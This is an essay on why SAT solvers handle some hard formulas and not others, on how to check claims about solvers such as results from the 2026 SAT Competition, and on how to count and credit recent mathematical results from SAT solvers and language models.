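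Much of the evidence comes from bounded model checking, in which a program turns a circuit into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the circuit can first reach a forbidden state at step K. Early formulas of this kind had tens of thousands of variables, and Fichte and colleagues report that clause-learning solvers were up to 100 times faster on them than any other approach. They also describe a race between 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, in which better algorithms mattered more than faster hardware. They also report that solvers do badly on certain random and cryptographic formulas.

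Some claims of this type are narrow enough to test. A feature model lists the options of a configurable program and the combinations that work. *SAT-based Analysis of Large Real-world Feature Models is Easy* (2015) limits its claim to models of real software, including one for the configuration of the Linux kernel, and warns that future feature models might be hard.

### Why many industrial formulas are easy

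The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have a hidden structure that solvers exploit without searching for it. One proposed structure is a backdoor, a small set of variables that, once given values, let a simple procedure such as unit propagation settle all the others. A formula describing a circuit with 30 inputs and a million gates may have a million variables, but the inputs determine every gate's output, so a program needs to try at most 2^30 combinations of input values. However, backdoors are a poor guide to what solvers do. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung et al., 2021) cites evidence that the size of a formula's backdoors doesn't correlate strongly with solving time.

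Another explanation is that industrial formulas often contain the tightly linked groups of variables mentioned with the VSIDS rule, where two variables are linked if they share a clause. Solvers are often faster on formulas with clear groups, but not always, because a group can contain a small, very hard random formula. Li and colleagues therefore measured groups within groups, and used these and a few other measurements to predict the logarithm of a solver's running time. The prediction accounted for 83 per cent of the variation overall, but the figure depended heavily on the kind of formula.

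| Kind of formula | Variation that the prediction accounts for |
|---|---|
| The competition's "agile" track | 94% |
| Combinatorial puzzles | 85% |
| Random | 81% |
| Verification | 74% |
| Cryptography | 48% |

Before making these predictions, Li and colleagues removed every formula that the solver had failed to finish in 5,000 seconds and every one that it had solved almost instantly. The figures therefore reflect how well the measurements rank formulas that the solver can finish in that time. They don't show that the measurements can distinguish these formulas from those it fails to finish.

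*Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, including Ganesh and Vardi, 2026) measured more directly how a solver's running time grows with the size of the formula. For each of 766 circuits from a hardware-checking competition, the researchers produced a formula for each number of steps from 1 to 100 and ran CaDiCaL on them. Running time grew roughly linearly for 333 circuits, faster but still polynomially for 268, and exponentially for 148. The other 17 gave too little data. The linear and exponential circuits had about the same ratio of clauses to variables, and both had tightly linked groups of variables, so neither property explains the difference.

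The amount a solver has to remember from one step to the next does seem to differ. Suppose a circuit holds a single bit that starts at 0 and never changes, and the forbidden state is a 1. After any number of steps, the solver needs to remember only that the bit is still 0, so each further step takes the same amount of work. In another circuit, the list of facts worth remembering may double in length every few steps. A proofdoor is a chain of summaries, one for each step, of what the solver needs to remember. An earlier theoretical paper proved that a formula with a small proofdoor has a resolution proof of polynomial length, and that an idealised clause-learning solver can find one efficiently.

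Zhang and colleagues tested this on the solver CaDiCaL by computing the summaries separately and checking whether its learned clauses had the same effect at the corresponding point in the search. With one method of computing the summaries, this held throughout the search for 102 of the 133 linear circuits on which the test finished, but for only 7 of the 18 exponential ones. The evidence on the exponential circuits is thin because the test ran out of time on another 53. Finding a small proofdoor is NP-hard, so proofdoors can explain why a formula was easy but aren't a practical way to predict whether one will be.

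The same study found that a solver's success depends partly on how the formula is written. Shuffling the clauses of the linear formulas and the entries within each clause, and occasionally swapping the roles of true and false for a variable, increased CaDiCaL's running time by 738 per cent on average, even though these changes don't make a formula harder in principle. An encoder that writes out a circuit step by step leaves the variables in a helpful order, which the solver's first choices apparently follow.

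### Small formulas that stay hard

Random 3-SAT formulas lack such structure. A program creates each clause by picking three variables at random and negating each with probability one half. The formulas are hardest for solvers near the threshold where solutions disappear, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. A formula with 500 variables has about 2,135 clauses there, compared with 444,238 for the empty hexagon, but a clause-learning solver can still fail on it if it has no solution. In 2001 Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen presented a solver that could handle unsatisfiable formulas with up to 700 variables. It was a look-ahead solver, the kind that does the splitting in cube-and-conquer.

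Finding a solution is far easier than proving that none exists. Survey propagation, a method from statistical physics, finds solutions to random formulas with a million variables and about 4.2 clauses per variable, just below the threshold. The claim that computers solve "random 3-SAT with a million variables" can therefore be true for satisfiable formulas, even though solvers still cannot prove that formulas a thousand times smaller are unsatisfiable.

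The difficulty comes from the kind of proof solvers produce. Because learned clauses come from resolution, a solver's run on an unsatisfiable formula amounts to a resolution proof. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that random formulas with enough clauses per variable to be unsatisfiable almost always need resolution proofs that grow exponentially with the number of variables. No rule for choosing variables or restarting can make a solver's proof shorter than that.

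Pigeonhole formulas are just as hard for resolution, though they are obviously unsatisfiable. They state that each of n + 1 pigeons sits in one of n holes and that no two pigeons share a hole. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, the formula has 110 variables, one for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. It has 11 clauses that give every pigeon a hole and 10 × 55 = 550 that keep any two pigeons out of the same hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof for these formulas grows exponentially with n.

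Symmetry breaking removes this obstacle, because all the holes are alike. Take four pigeons and three holes. If the pigeons fit, we could renumber the holes so that pigeon 1 was in hole 1, pigeon 2 in hole 2 and pigeon 3 in hole 3. Adding these three facts as clauses therefore can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Unit propagation then rules out every hole for pigeon 4, which makes the clause requiring a hole for pigeon 4 false. For n holes, this takes only n extra clauses. Short proofs that introduce new variables also get around Haken's bound. Stephen Cook found such proofs in 1976, and DRAT files allow new variables too.

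Neither approach is known to help with random 3-SAT. Symmetry breaking relies on swaps of variables that leave the formula unchanged. Near the threshold, such swaps almost never exist, because each variable appears in about 13 clauses with randomly chosen partners.

Symmetry-breaking programs have to find the interchangeable parts of a problem from its list of clauses alone. Both the sequential and the parallel winner of the 2026 SAT Competition included one such program, Satsuma. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues explain in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (2026) that Satsuma adds short symmetry-breaking clauses, simplifies the formula and looks for symmetries again, until it finds no more or reaches a limit. They run it before the solver Kissat simplifies the formula, because eliminating variables can hide symmetries.

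### What the 2026 SAT Competition measured

The competition's three main results, as SAtRes gives them, look similar until one works out how much computing each track allowed.

| Track | Cores | Time limit per formula | Processor time allowed | Formulas the winner solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 seconds | 300 |
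| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 160,000 seconds | 301 |

The cloud winner had 32 times as much processor time per formula as the sequential winner and solved 25 more formulas. The extra processors mainly shortened the wait, with a time limit of just over three minutes instead of 83. We would expect this pattern if running time rises steeply on the remaining formulas, although the tracks also differed in their solvers and machines. The parallel runner-up solved 282 formulas, and the cloud winner had no qualified competitor.

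The share of formulas solved is harder to determine, because the SAT Competition planned to use between 300 and 600 formulas and SAtRes gives no total. If all three tracks used the same set, it contained at least 301 formulas, so the sequential winner solved between 46 and 92 per cent of them.

Even an exact percentage would depend on how the organisers built the set. According to the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, every team in the main track had to submit 20 new formulas, including at least ten that MiniSat could not solve in a minute but the team's own solver could solve within an hour. The page lists the rule for choosing among the submissions as "TBA". The requirement keeps out many of the easy formulas that engineers solve every day, so results on the set understate how well solvers do in ordinary use. It also favours formulas that at least one entrant can already solve, which pushes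 the results up. However, Codel and colleagues list 62 of the 400 formulas in the older 2025 set as having no known answer.

Solvers are not getting worse, even though the counts of solved formulas have fallen from year to year. The sequential winner solved 327 formulas in 2025 and 276 in 2026. The parallel winner's count fell from 353 in 2024, according to *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024), to 337 and then 300. In the cloud track, the count was 341 in 2022, according to *SAT Competition 2022* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2022), and 301 in 2026.

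Each year's competition uses different formulas and conditions. In 2025, the time limit in the parallel track fell from 5,000 to 1,000 seconds, and there was no cloud track. The sequential track moved that year to machines with 30 gigabytes of memory, where developers had been used to 128, and several runs crashed. The choice of formulas alone can also change the result. When Biere and colleagues ran the same 2022 version of Kissat on the same machines, it solved 256 of the 400 formulas from 2019, 277 from 2020, 290 from 2021 and 281 from 2022. Measuring progress therefore requires running old and new solvers on the same formulas, with the same machines and limits.

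### Seven checks for a claim

These checks apply to SAT solvers and to any other program for an NP-hard problem. The first two need only a careful reading of the claim, while the later ones need data or a computer.

1. **Name the family.** "Verification" and "scheduling" are fields, each with easy and hard problems. "Can this circuit fail at step K?" defines a family, because K can grow while everything else stays the same. The description should include the encoding, since shuffled formulas can take much longer.

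2. **Ask who chose the instances.** A report on a 2025 seminar for competition organisers, *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning* (Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues), notes that test sets often come from areas where current tools already do well, or from a small group of contributors. A published selection method makes this easier to judge. For the 2026 competition in pseudo-Boolean solving, whose problems use weighted sums of true/false variables, CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* provides the selection program and the random seed.

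3. **Plot time against size.** Suppose a solver takes 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds for 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps. If the time keeps doubling every ten steps, 100 steps take under nine minutes, 200 take six days and 300 take 17 years. If the four times are 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds and grow at the same rate, 300 steps take half a minute. The plot needs closely spaced sizes. For one of Zhang and colleagues' circuits, called 6s54, the time grew linearly for even numbers of steps and exponentially for odd ones, so a test on even numbers alone would have missed the problem.

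4. **Separate solutions from proofs that none exist.** In an optimisation problem, "solved" may mean only that the program found a good answer. In the seminar report, Thorsten Koch warns that makers of quantum computers and other new hardware claim to solve NP-hard problems, while their machines mainly find good solutions without proving that these are the best. Any order of the cities is a valid tour for a travelling salesman, so finding some tour is easy. The results of the 2026 optimisation contest run by MiniZinc (2026) mark "solution found" and "search complete" separately.

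5. **Compare with a current solver.** Both programs must run on the same machine with the same limit. Beating MiniSat, whose main versions date from the 2000s, shows little about 2026. The time limit matters too, because a generous one lets weaker solvers catch up and a short one exaggerates small differences.

6. **Check the proofs.** Proofs were compulsory in the sequential track of the 2026 competition but not in the parallel one, so the parallel track's "unsatisfiable" answers may include errors. In 2025 a formula also counted as unsolved if the checker took longer than 45,000 seconds, nine times the solver's own limit.

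7. **Test unseen instances.** *SAT-ACT* (2026) trained a neural network on competition formulas from 2017 to 2022 to help CaDiCaL choose variables, then tested it on the 1,200 formulas from 2023 to 2025. The helped version solved 21 formulas that plain CaDiCaL missed, and missed 16 that plain CaDiCaL solved. Both solved another 752, and neither solved the remaining 411. The network is thus a small improvement on newer formulas, and a third of the set remained unsolved.

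### A true claim and a misleading one

It is true that CaDiCaL's running time grows roughly in proportion to formula size on 333 of 766 circuit families, for up to 100 steps. The researchers named these families, took the circuits from a standard suite that wasn't compiled to favor the solver, and also reported the families on which it did badly. They stopped adding steps as soon as a formula became satisfiable, so almost all the points on the curves are proofs that the circuit can't fail within the given number of steps, which is the harder kind of answer.

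The labels come from fitting curves. Zhang and colleagues gave the linear fit a small advantage to keep noise from favouring the more flexible polynomial, so some of the 333 families labelled linear may scale slightly worse than linearly. They ran the solver with deletion of learned clauses switched off, but 730 of the 766 families kept their labels when they switched it on. With an older DPLL solver, only 169 families were linear and 236 were exponential, so clause learning makes a difference on these circuits.

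CaDiCaL also ran without its usual simplification steps, and the full solver could do better. An engineer who relies on the verdict for a particular circuit should still run a checker on its proof file. The claim doesn't cover 1,000 steps or circuits outside the suite. If shortened to "SAT solvers routinely verify hardware", it would no longer pass the first check, because the same solver took exponential time on 148 families from the same suite.

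*Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) presents primo, an AI-written SMT solver for formulas that combine linear inequalities over the real numbers with "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-hard, since any SAT formula can be written in this form. Before any tuning, primo solved 98.5 per cent of 194 competition problems within 1,200 seconds. Someone could use this accurate figure to make the misleading claim that a computer now solves an NP-hard problem almost every time.

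The claim fails at the second check. The 194 problems belong to the set that the developers used for tuning, and for that set they picked only problems that some configurations of the solvers solved within 10 seconds and others didn't. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* points out that with 120 times as long, every solver could solve nearly all of them. The 98.5 per cent mostly reflects how the developers chose the problems.

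The 519 problems in the full competition set have no common measure of size, so solving time cannot be plotted against size. Five configurations ran on all of them, and together they solved all but 8. Four of the configurations, all versions of primo or the established solver OpenSMT, had totals within 5 problems of one another at a limit of 1,200 seconds, but their totals differed by as many as 63 at 30 seconds. Comparing totals at 1,200 seconds is therefore weak evidence of which solver is better, and no evidence of how any of them would perform on larger problems.

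The results on the 325 problems that the developers never used for tuning support a more modest claim. The tuned version of primo solved five more of the 519 problems than the default version, and four of those five were among the 325. On the 483 problems that all five configurations solved, the tuned version was almost twice as fast as the default, taking 7,284 seconds in total compared with 13,648.

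## How much each method has contributed

Selective reporting distorts claims about machines in mathematics, as it does claims about solvers. A list of solved problems shows what a method can do, but it gives no success rate unless someone also records the failures. Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that most of the evidence about AI had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom summarise his objections in *FrontierMath Erdős*: companies announce successes but not failures and often don't disclose the cost, and outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the model or how much of the solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

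A fair count needs a list of problems chosen before the attempts began and a record of every attempt. It also needs a rule for weighing importance, so that a passing question from a 1975 paper doesn't count as much as the Riemann hypothesis, and a rule for dividing credit, because many results involve people, language models and other software together. Each of the counts below lacks at least one of these.

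### The December count

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, which avoids hand-picked examples. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 fell within about six months of 2026. That is more than fell from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the best earlier year had four. The figure measures the pace of mathematics during a wave of AI results, so it doesn't show how the credit divides between people and programs.

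Mentions are an imperfect measure of importance. Every paper that assumes a conjecture mentions it, and problems in fields that publish a lot rank higher. Questions without a well-known name are hardly counted. Very few papers discuss how many points guarantee an empty hexagon, so this kind of ranking gives almost no weight to the questions SAT solvers have settled.

One proof can also settle several entries. For example, the local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, and the generalized Riemann hypothesis includes the ordinary one. But even if every proof had settled two of the 32 problems, there would still be 16 separate results in half a year, four times the earlier record for a whole year.

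Problems that stayed open for decades also had longer to collect mentions than problems solved quickly, so the ranking may leave out some successes from earlier years. But this would explain the whole jump only if the ranking left out more than nine in ten of those successes.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, despite its refutation of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The comparison covers at most 300 problems, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Counterexamples also made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release, but the two counts probably share many results.

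ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) measures importance differently. Language models compare problems in pairs on criteria such as fame, reach across fields and practical impact, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into a ranking. OpenAI's October results included 90 of these 500 problems. The list can include less famous problems that a count of mentions would miss, but it relies on language models to assess importance and is also used to measure what they have achieved. It ranks some subproblems separately, so a single proof can count more than once here too.

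### Other lists and their denominators

Several older lists meet the first requirement, because mathematicians wrote them long before anyone could try them on a language model. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked five of them in August and found three AI solutions from that year. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems. The other two addressed problems on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, and one settled only half of its problem. The study calls this weak evidence of acceleration. Two more problems from the lists have been settled since then, the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

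The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, shows no such change. People had resolved 17 by August 2026, 13 of them by 2010, and none of the solutions credits AI. Many of the questions ask for an algorithm or a proof that a problem is NP-hard. They are less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, and few people may have tried language models on them.

The list of Erdős problems is much longer, but its history is hard to use as a baseline. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), it had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, Bloom's website changed 111 problems from open to solved, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. *How much has discovery accelerated?* dated the solutions by the papers that contain them, a method Bloom warns against,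 and found a rise in 2024, before AI solutions became common.

Old solutions can also make a model look better than it is. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto announced a solution to Erdős problem 333, which looked like the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto and Liam Price found their solution to problem 728 ten days later, and nobody has found an earlier one.

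Google DeepMind has published the number of problems attempted, as well as the number solved, for two runs. In January 2026, its researchers reported that they had tried a model on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. These 13 are probably the 6.5 per cent of 200 proposed solutions that *LeanMarathon* describes as meaningfully correct. In May, another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 problems, all of which had already been written in formal logic, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

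| List | Problems | Solved with AI | Date and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smale's problems | 18 | 1 | by August 2026 |
| Green's problems | 101 entries | 1, and half of another | by August 2026 |
| Open Problems Project | 78 | 0 | by August 2026 |
| Erdős problems, first DeepMind run | 700 | 4 new, 9 already in print | January 2026 |
| Erdős problems, second DeepMind run | 353 | 9 | May 2026 |
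| FrontierMath open problems | 50 | 3 | about August 2026 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | GPT-6 Astra, $300 per problem |
| First Proof, third batch | 10 | 9 | best of five systems, October 2026 |

Epoch AI collected the FrontierMath open problems as a test for AI. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, three of them had been solved, and those were among the less interesting ones. The newsletter also reports that all of Bloom's ten favourite Erdős problems except the unit-distance problem were still open. OpenAI had presumably tried all ten.

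The last two rows of the table come closest to a controlled test. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and five AI systems tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the other four solved none. First Proof (2026) used ten research problems that people had already solved, with proofs of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours, and thirty experts graded the answers without knowing their source. Systems lost points for wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for a total of $36, and a more expensive system built on it solved nine.

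Within a few months, one model scored 70 per cent on the First Proof problems, which people graded, and 3 per cent on the Erdős problems in the FrontierMath test. The First Proof problems had short solutions, while some of the Erdős problems may have none that anyone could find. Bloom also chose the Erdős problems from those left after people had been trying language models on the list for most of a year. The FrontierMath test accepted only Lean proofs, which probably lowered the score further. A success rate therefore depends at least as much on who chose the problems as on the model.

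### Objects, impossibilities and general statements

Nobody seems to keep a comparable list for SAT solvers. Researchers publish the formulas their solvers finish and only occasionally mention the others, as Konev and Lisitsa did with discrepancy 3. A count of SAT results therefore doesn't give a success rate, and neither does a company's announcement. The table sorts twelve SAT results since 2014 by the three kinds of question from the first section, next to the best-known results from language models.

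| Kind of question | SAT solvers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | EFX counterexample; pairs of ten-by-ten grids; longer weak Schur colouring | Jacobian counterexample; through search programs, a larger cap set and elliptic curves of higher rank |
| Show that none exists at a fixed size | Erdős discrepancy 2; Pythagorean triples; Schur number five; Keller's conjecture in dimension seven; empty hexagon; covers of 39 points; five-voter tournaments; no three in line; smallest doubly saturated R(4,5) graph | few, if any |
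| Prove a statement for all sizes | only after people have reduced it to a finite check | cycle double cover; unit distances; Unique Games; Riemann hypothesis |

Nine of the twelve SAT results show that something doesn't exist at a fixed size. Three of those nine, on Pythagorean triples, Keller's conjecture and the empty hexagon, also answer a question about infinitely many objects. In each of the three, a mathematical argument made without the solver connects the finite formula to the general statement.

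Most of the language models' successes are in the bottom row, but they also find objects that a SAT solver couldn't search for, such as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volumes near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, then according to the conjecture another polynomial map undoes the first. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge published an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. But the polynomials' coefficients can be any numbers, so there is no finite list of candidates to encode as clauses for a SAT solver. The counterexample does not settle the conjecture in two dimensions.

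The middle row of the language models' column is harder to fill. One of OpenAI's October results, the proof that five colours are not enough for the plane, arguably belongs there. A 1951 theorem by Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős implies that some finite set of points must also need six colours, so the result guarantees an impossibility at a fixed size, although the proof doesn't work by checking a particular finite set.

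### Did SAT solvers alone go beyond human reach?

In November 2025, Heule thought that only SAT solvers had solved problems beyond human reach. Good evidence supported his comparison with language models. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in an interview before the 2026 wave that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as the easy or middling problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a strong student could have solved them in a few hours. But even then, Heule's claim overlooked first-order provers. EQP had settled the Robbins conjecture in 1996, after sixty years of human attempts.

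The results of 2026 refute the view if "beyond human reach" means that capable people had tried and failed. The unit-distance conjecture meets that test, and the Riemann hypothesis meets it better than any other problem. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the unit-distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof came close.

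A stricter meaning requires that no person could carry out the argument at all. SAT solvers still have the clearest examples, such as the Pythagorean triples proof, whose 200 terabytes of steps no one will ever work through by hand. The unit-distance proof does not meet this standard, because nine mathematicians published comments on it with a streamlined version, and others improved the result within weeks. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17 million lines, may meet it until someone finds the shorter argument that Alpöge expects.

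### Have language models made solvers obsolete?

Nobody is known to have proved the main finite results without a SAT solver. These results are the best test of the view that a program able to prove the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't need one. Tao's theorem about the discrepancy problem covers every bound, but it doesn't show that the longest sequence of discrepancy 2 has 1,160 terms. Similarly, OpenAI's August result on Erdős problem 183 is about growth, and it doesn't improve the bound of 162 people that Schur number five gives for five colours.

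A short general proof of such a value may not exist. The colourings for Pythagorean triples stop at 7,824 because of four particular numbers whose colours depend on thousands of other triples. A language model might find a reason for that, but it might just as easily find that there is none beyond the calculation. It would then have to run a search, which a SAT solver already does well. This fits the tests described earlier, in which most of the models did much better when they could run programs, including solvers.

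If most of the problems that mathematicians care about are general statements, SAT solvers will plausibly account for a small share of progress, even while they remain the best tool for their own kind of question. ProofAtlas' list of 500 problems has 117 in number theory and 73 in geometry and topology, but only 34 in combinatorics and discrete geometry, where most of the SAT results come from. SAT solvers will have a small share of the total on any list with a similar mix of problems.

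Solvers are also still improving through ordinary development. Gurobi, which makes a commercial solver for optimisation problems with whole-number variables, reported gains of 0.6 to 13 per cent in each of its four releases from 2022 to 2025 and credited none of them to AI. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found no acceleration in these gains, but the data end before the better models of 2026.

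### Who gets the credit in mixed work

A simple scale for crediting language models, which also works for solvers, has three grades. In an AI-discovered result, the model produces the central proof or object, and people check it and write it up. In a co-developed result, people lead the work but the model supplies essential steps. In an AI-assisted result, the main ideas come from people and the model helps, for instance by writing a search program.

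| Result | Solver | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | co-developed | none |
| EFX counterexample | discovered | none |
| Cycle double cover | none | discovered |
| Riemann hypothesis | none | co-developed |
| Doubly saturated Ramsey graphs, general theorem | assisted | co-developed |
| Smallest doubly saturated R(4,5) graph | co-developed | none |

Some of these grades are debatable. In the Ramsey case, ChatGPT found the rule for the graphs and the proof, which could justify "discovered". But people guessed that the graphs would be circulant, and they steered the model away from several dead ends. The paper also gets two grades, because the solver, not the model, ruled out smaller graphs. Grading each result separately makes more sense than grading a whole paper.

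The scale also does not show some of the human work. *How much has discovery accelerated?* notes that many discoveries came from generic prompts that seem to contain no expertise, but experts may have chosen the problem, trained the model or checked the answer. Price, for example, admits to not knowing enough mathematics to verify the chatbots' solutions, so Barreto helped find mathematicians who could. Bloom complains about long machine-written papers that no human has read or will read, and the solutions would have been among them without these mathematicians.

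Some people give language models more credit than convention requires. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and has published on several Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that "a lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI". Van Doorn still simplifies and generalises the arguments, and the published proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's.

Mathematicians whose earlier work a model uses can get no credit at all. First Proof's reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Bloom had made the same criticism of the cycle double cover proof. Credit is more contentious when the problem is famous. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem immediately set off a debate about the human and machine contributions.

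### What would have happened without each tool

Grades describe who did what, but a tool's contribution also depends on whether the result would have appeared without it. Mathematicians had known since 2006 that some number of points always guarantees an empty hexagon, but proving by hand that 30 are enough seems infeasible. Without the tool used on the discrepancy problem, we would lack only the value 1,160.

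In the Ramsey case, a few lines of code could have found the first example without a solver by trying all 512 circulant graphs. The solver's earlier runs saved time by showing that the search had to start at 19 vertices, but only the proof that no smaller graph exists depended on the solver. The general theorem has an elementary proof that a person could have found, but nobody had taken up the question since the early 1980s.

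The unit-distance refutation would probably have taken much longer without a language model, because specialists believed the conjecture and had little reason to look for a counterexample. Bloom and three other mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers. They found sets whose numbers of distinct sums and products both grow more slowly than he expected. The model gets no credit for this on any list of AI results, though its idea may have made the work possible.

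Any particular model is much less likely to have been essential. Understanding AI reports that Alpöge reproduced five of OpenAI's ten August results with a version of Claude. Alpöge may have benefited from knowing that solutions existed, but two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other. Without OpenAI, another company would probably have announced many of the same results within months.

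For the smaller problems, AI's contribution has to be judged against what people would have solved if they had kept working. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved a problem at the first attempt after Gowers had spent considerable time on it. Gowers might have solved them eventually. This comparison is getting harder to make because people are leaving these problems to AI. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was no point in trying any more, and Tao has stepped back from the Erdős website to concentrate on other work. Any future comparison of AI with the human rate of solving these problems will have to use the rate from before 2026.
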